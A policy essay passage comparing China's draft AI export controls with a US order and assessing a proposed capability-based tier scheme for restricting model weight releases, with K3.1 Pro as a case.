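On October 16, 2026, between the June order in Washington and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but would not cover foreigners' use of one through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through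 a simplified licensing procedure. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

Unlike the American order, China's draft would regulate the transfer of the model itself but not hosted use, an approach that fits the technical facts better.

Exempting what is already public is also sensible, since no licence requirement can recall it. The simplified procedure for new open-source releases is harder to justify as a safety measure. Publishing a model's weights makes it permanently available to everyone, yet would face a lighter procedure than installing the model on the server of one known foreign customer. China may have commercial and diplomatic reasons to favour open releases, which have won its laboratories users around the world. If preventing misuse is a serious aim, the simplified procedure would need to include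 a test of what the model can do.

The effect of the final rules will also depend heavily on what they count as open source. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

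### A proposal to keep only the most capable models behind controlled access

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, propose basing a model's release conditions on its capabilities. Tier 1 would cover small models for education, with open weights and anonymous use. Tier 2 would cover more capable models for research and business, with registration, identity checks and monitoring that are stricter for more capable models. Some Tier 2 models could still be open. Tier 3 would cover models at or near the frontier, available to vetted organisations only through hosted or similarly controlled access. Independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes would set and administer the tiers, so companies would no longer decide who gets access to the models they sell.

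An assessor would rate each model from 1 to 3 on capability ($C$), autonomy ($A$), the consequences of failure in its field ($D$), and declared use and demonstrated safety ($S$). The model's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

Taking the maximum prevents a developer from offsetting a dangerous ability with a harmless description. A model sold for teaching chemistry goes into Tier 3 if tests show that it can help design a weapon. The rule can also be too strict. A small model that forecasts demand on a power grid might rate 1 for capability and autonomy but 3 for its field. A university would then be unable to publish the model, even though its weights would be of little use to an attacker.

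K3.1 Pro would almost certainly belong in Tier 3, which covers models whose weights nobody may publish. Toh and Jain want tests of dangerous abilities to decide the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3, but they do not give the scores that separate the tiers, so two assessors could disagree about which tier the same 81% score belongs in. The meaning of "at or near the frontier" matters even more. If it is relative to the best model of the day, K3.1 Pro could move down a tier within a year, and the scheme would only delay the publication of weights. If it is a fixed level of danger, models above that level would stay closed for good, and small developers would depend permanently on whoever is allowed to host them.

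Toh and Jain admit that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers in some countries will publish anyway. The last problem is the most serious in 2026. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If only Western governments adopted the tiers, the rules would bind Amazon but not Moonshot, and developers could still download the strongest open models. China's draft controls at least create an authority that could refuse a dangerous release, if Beijing chose to use it that way.
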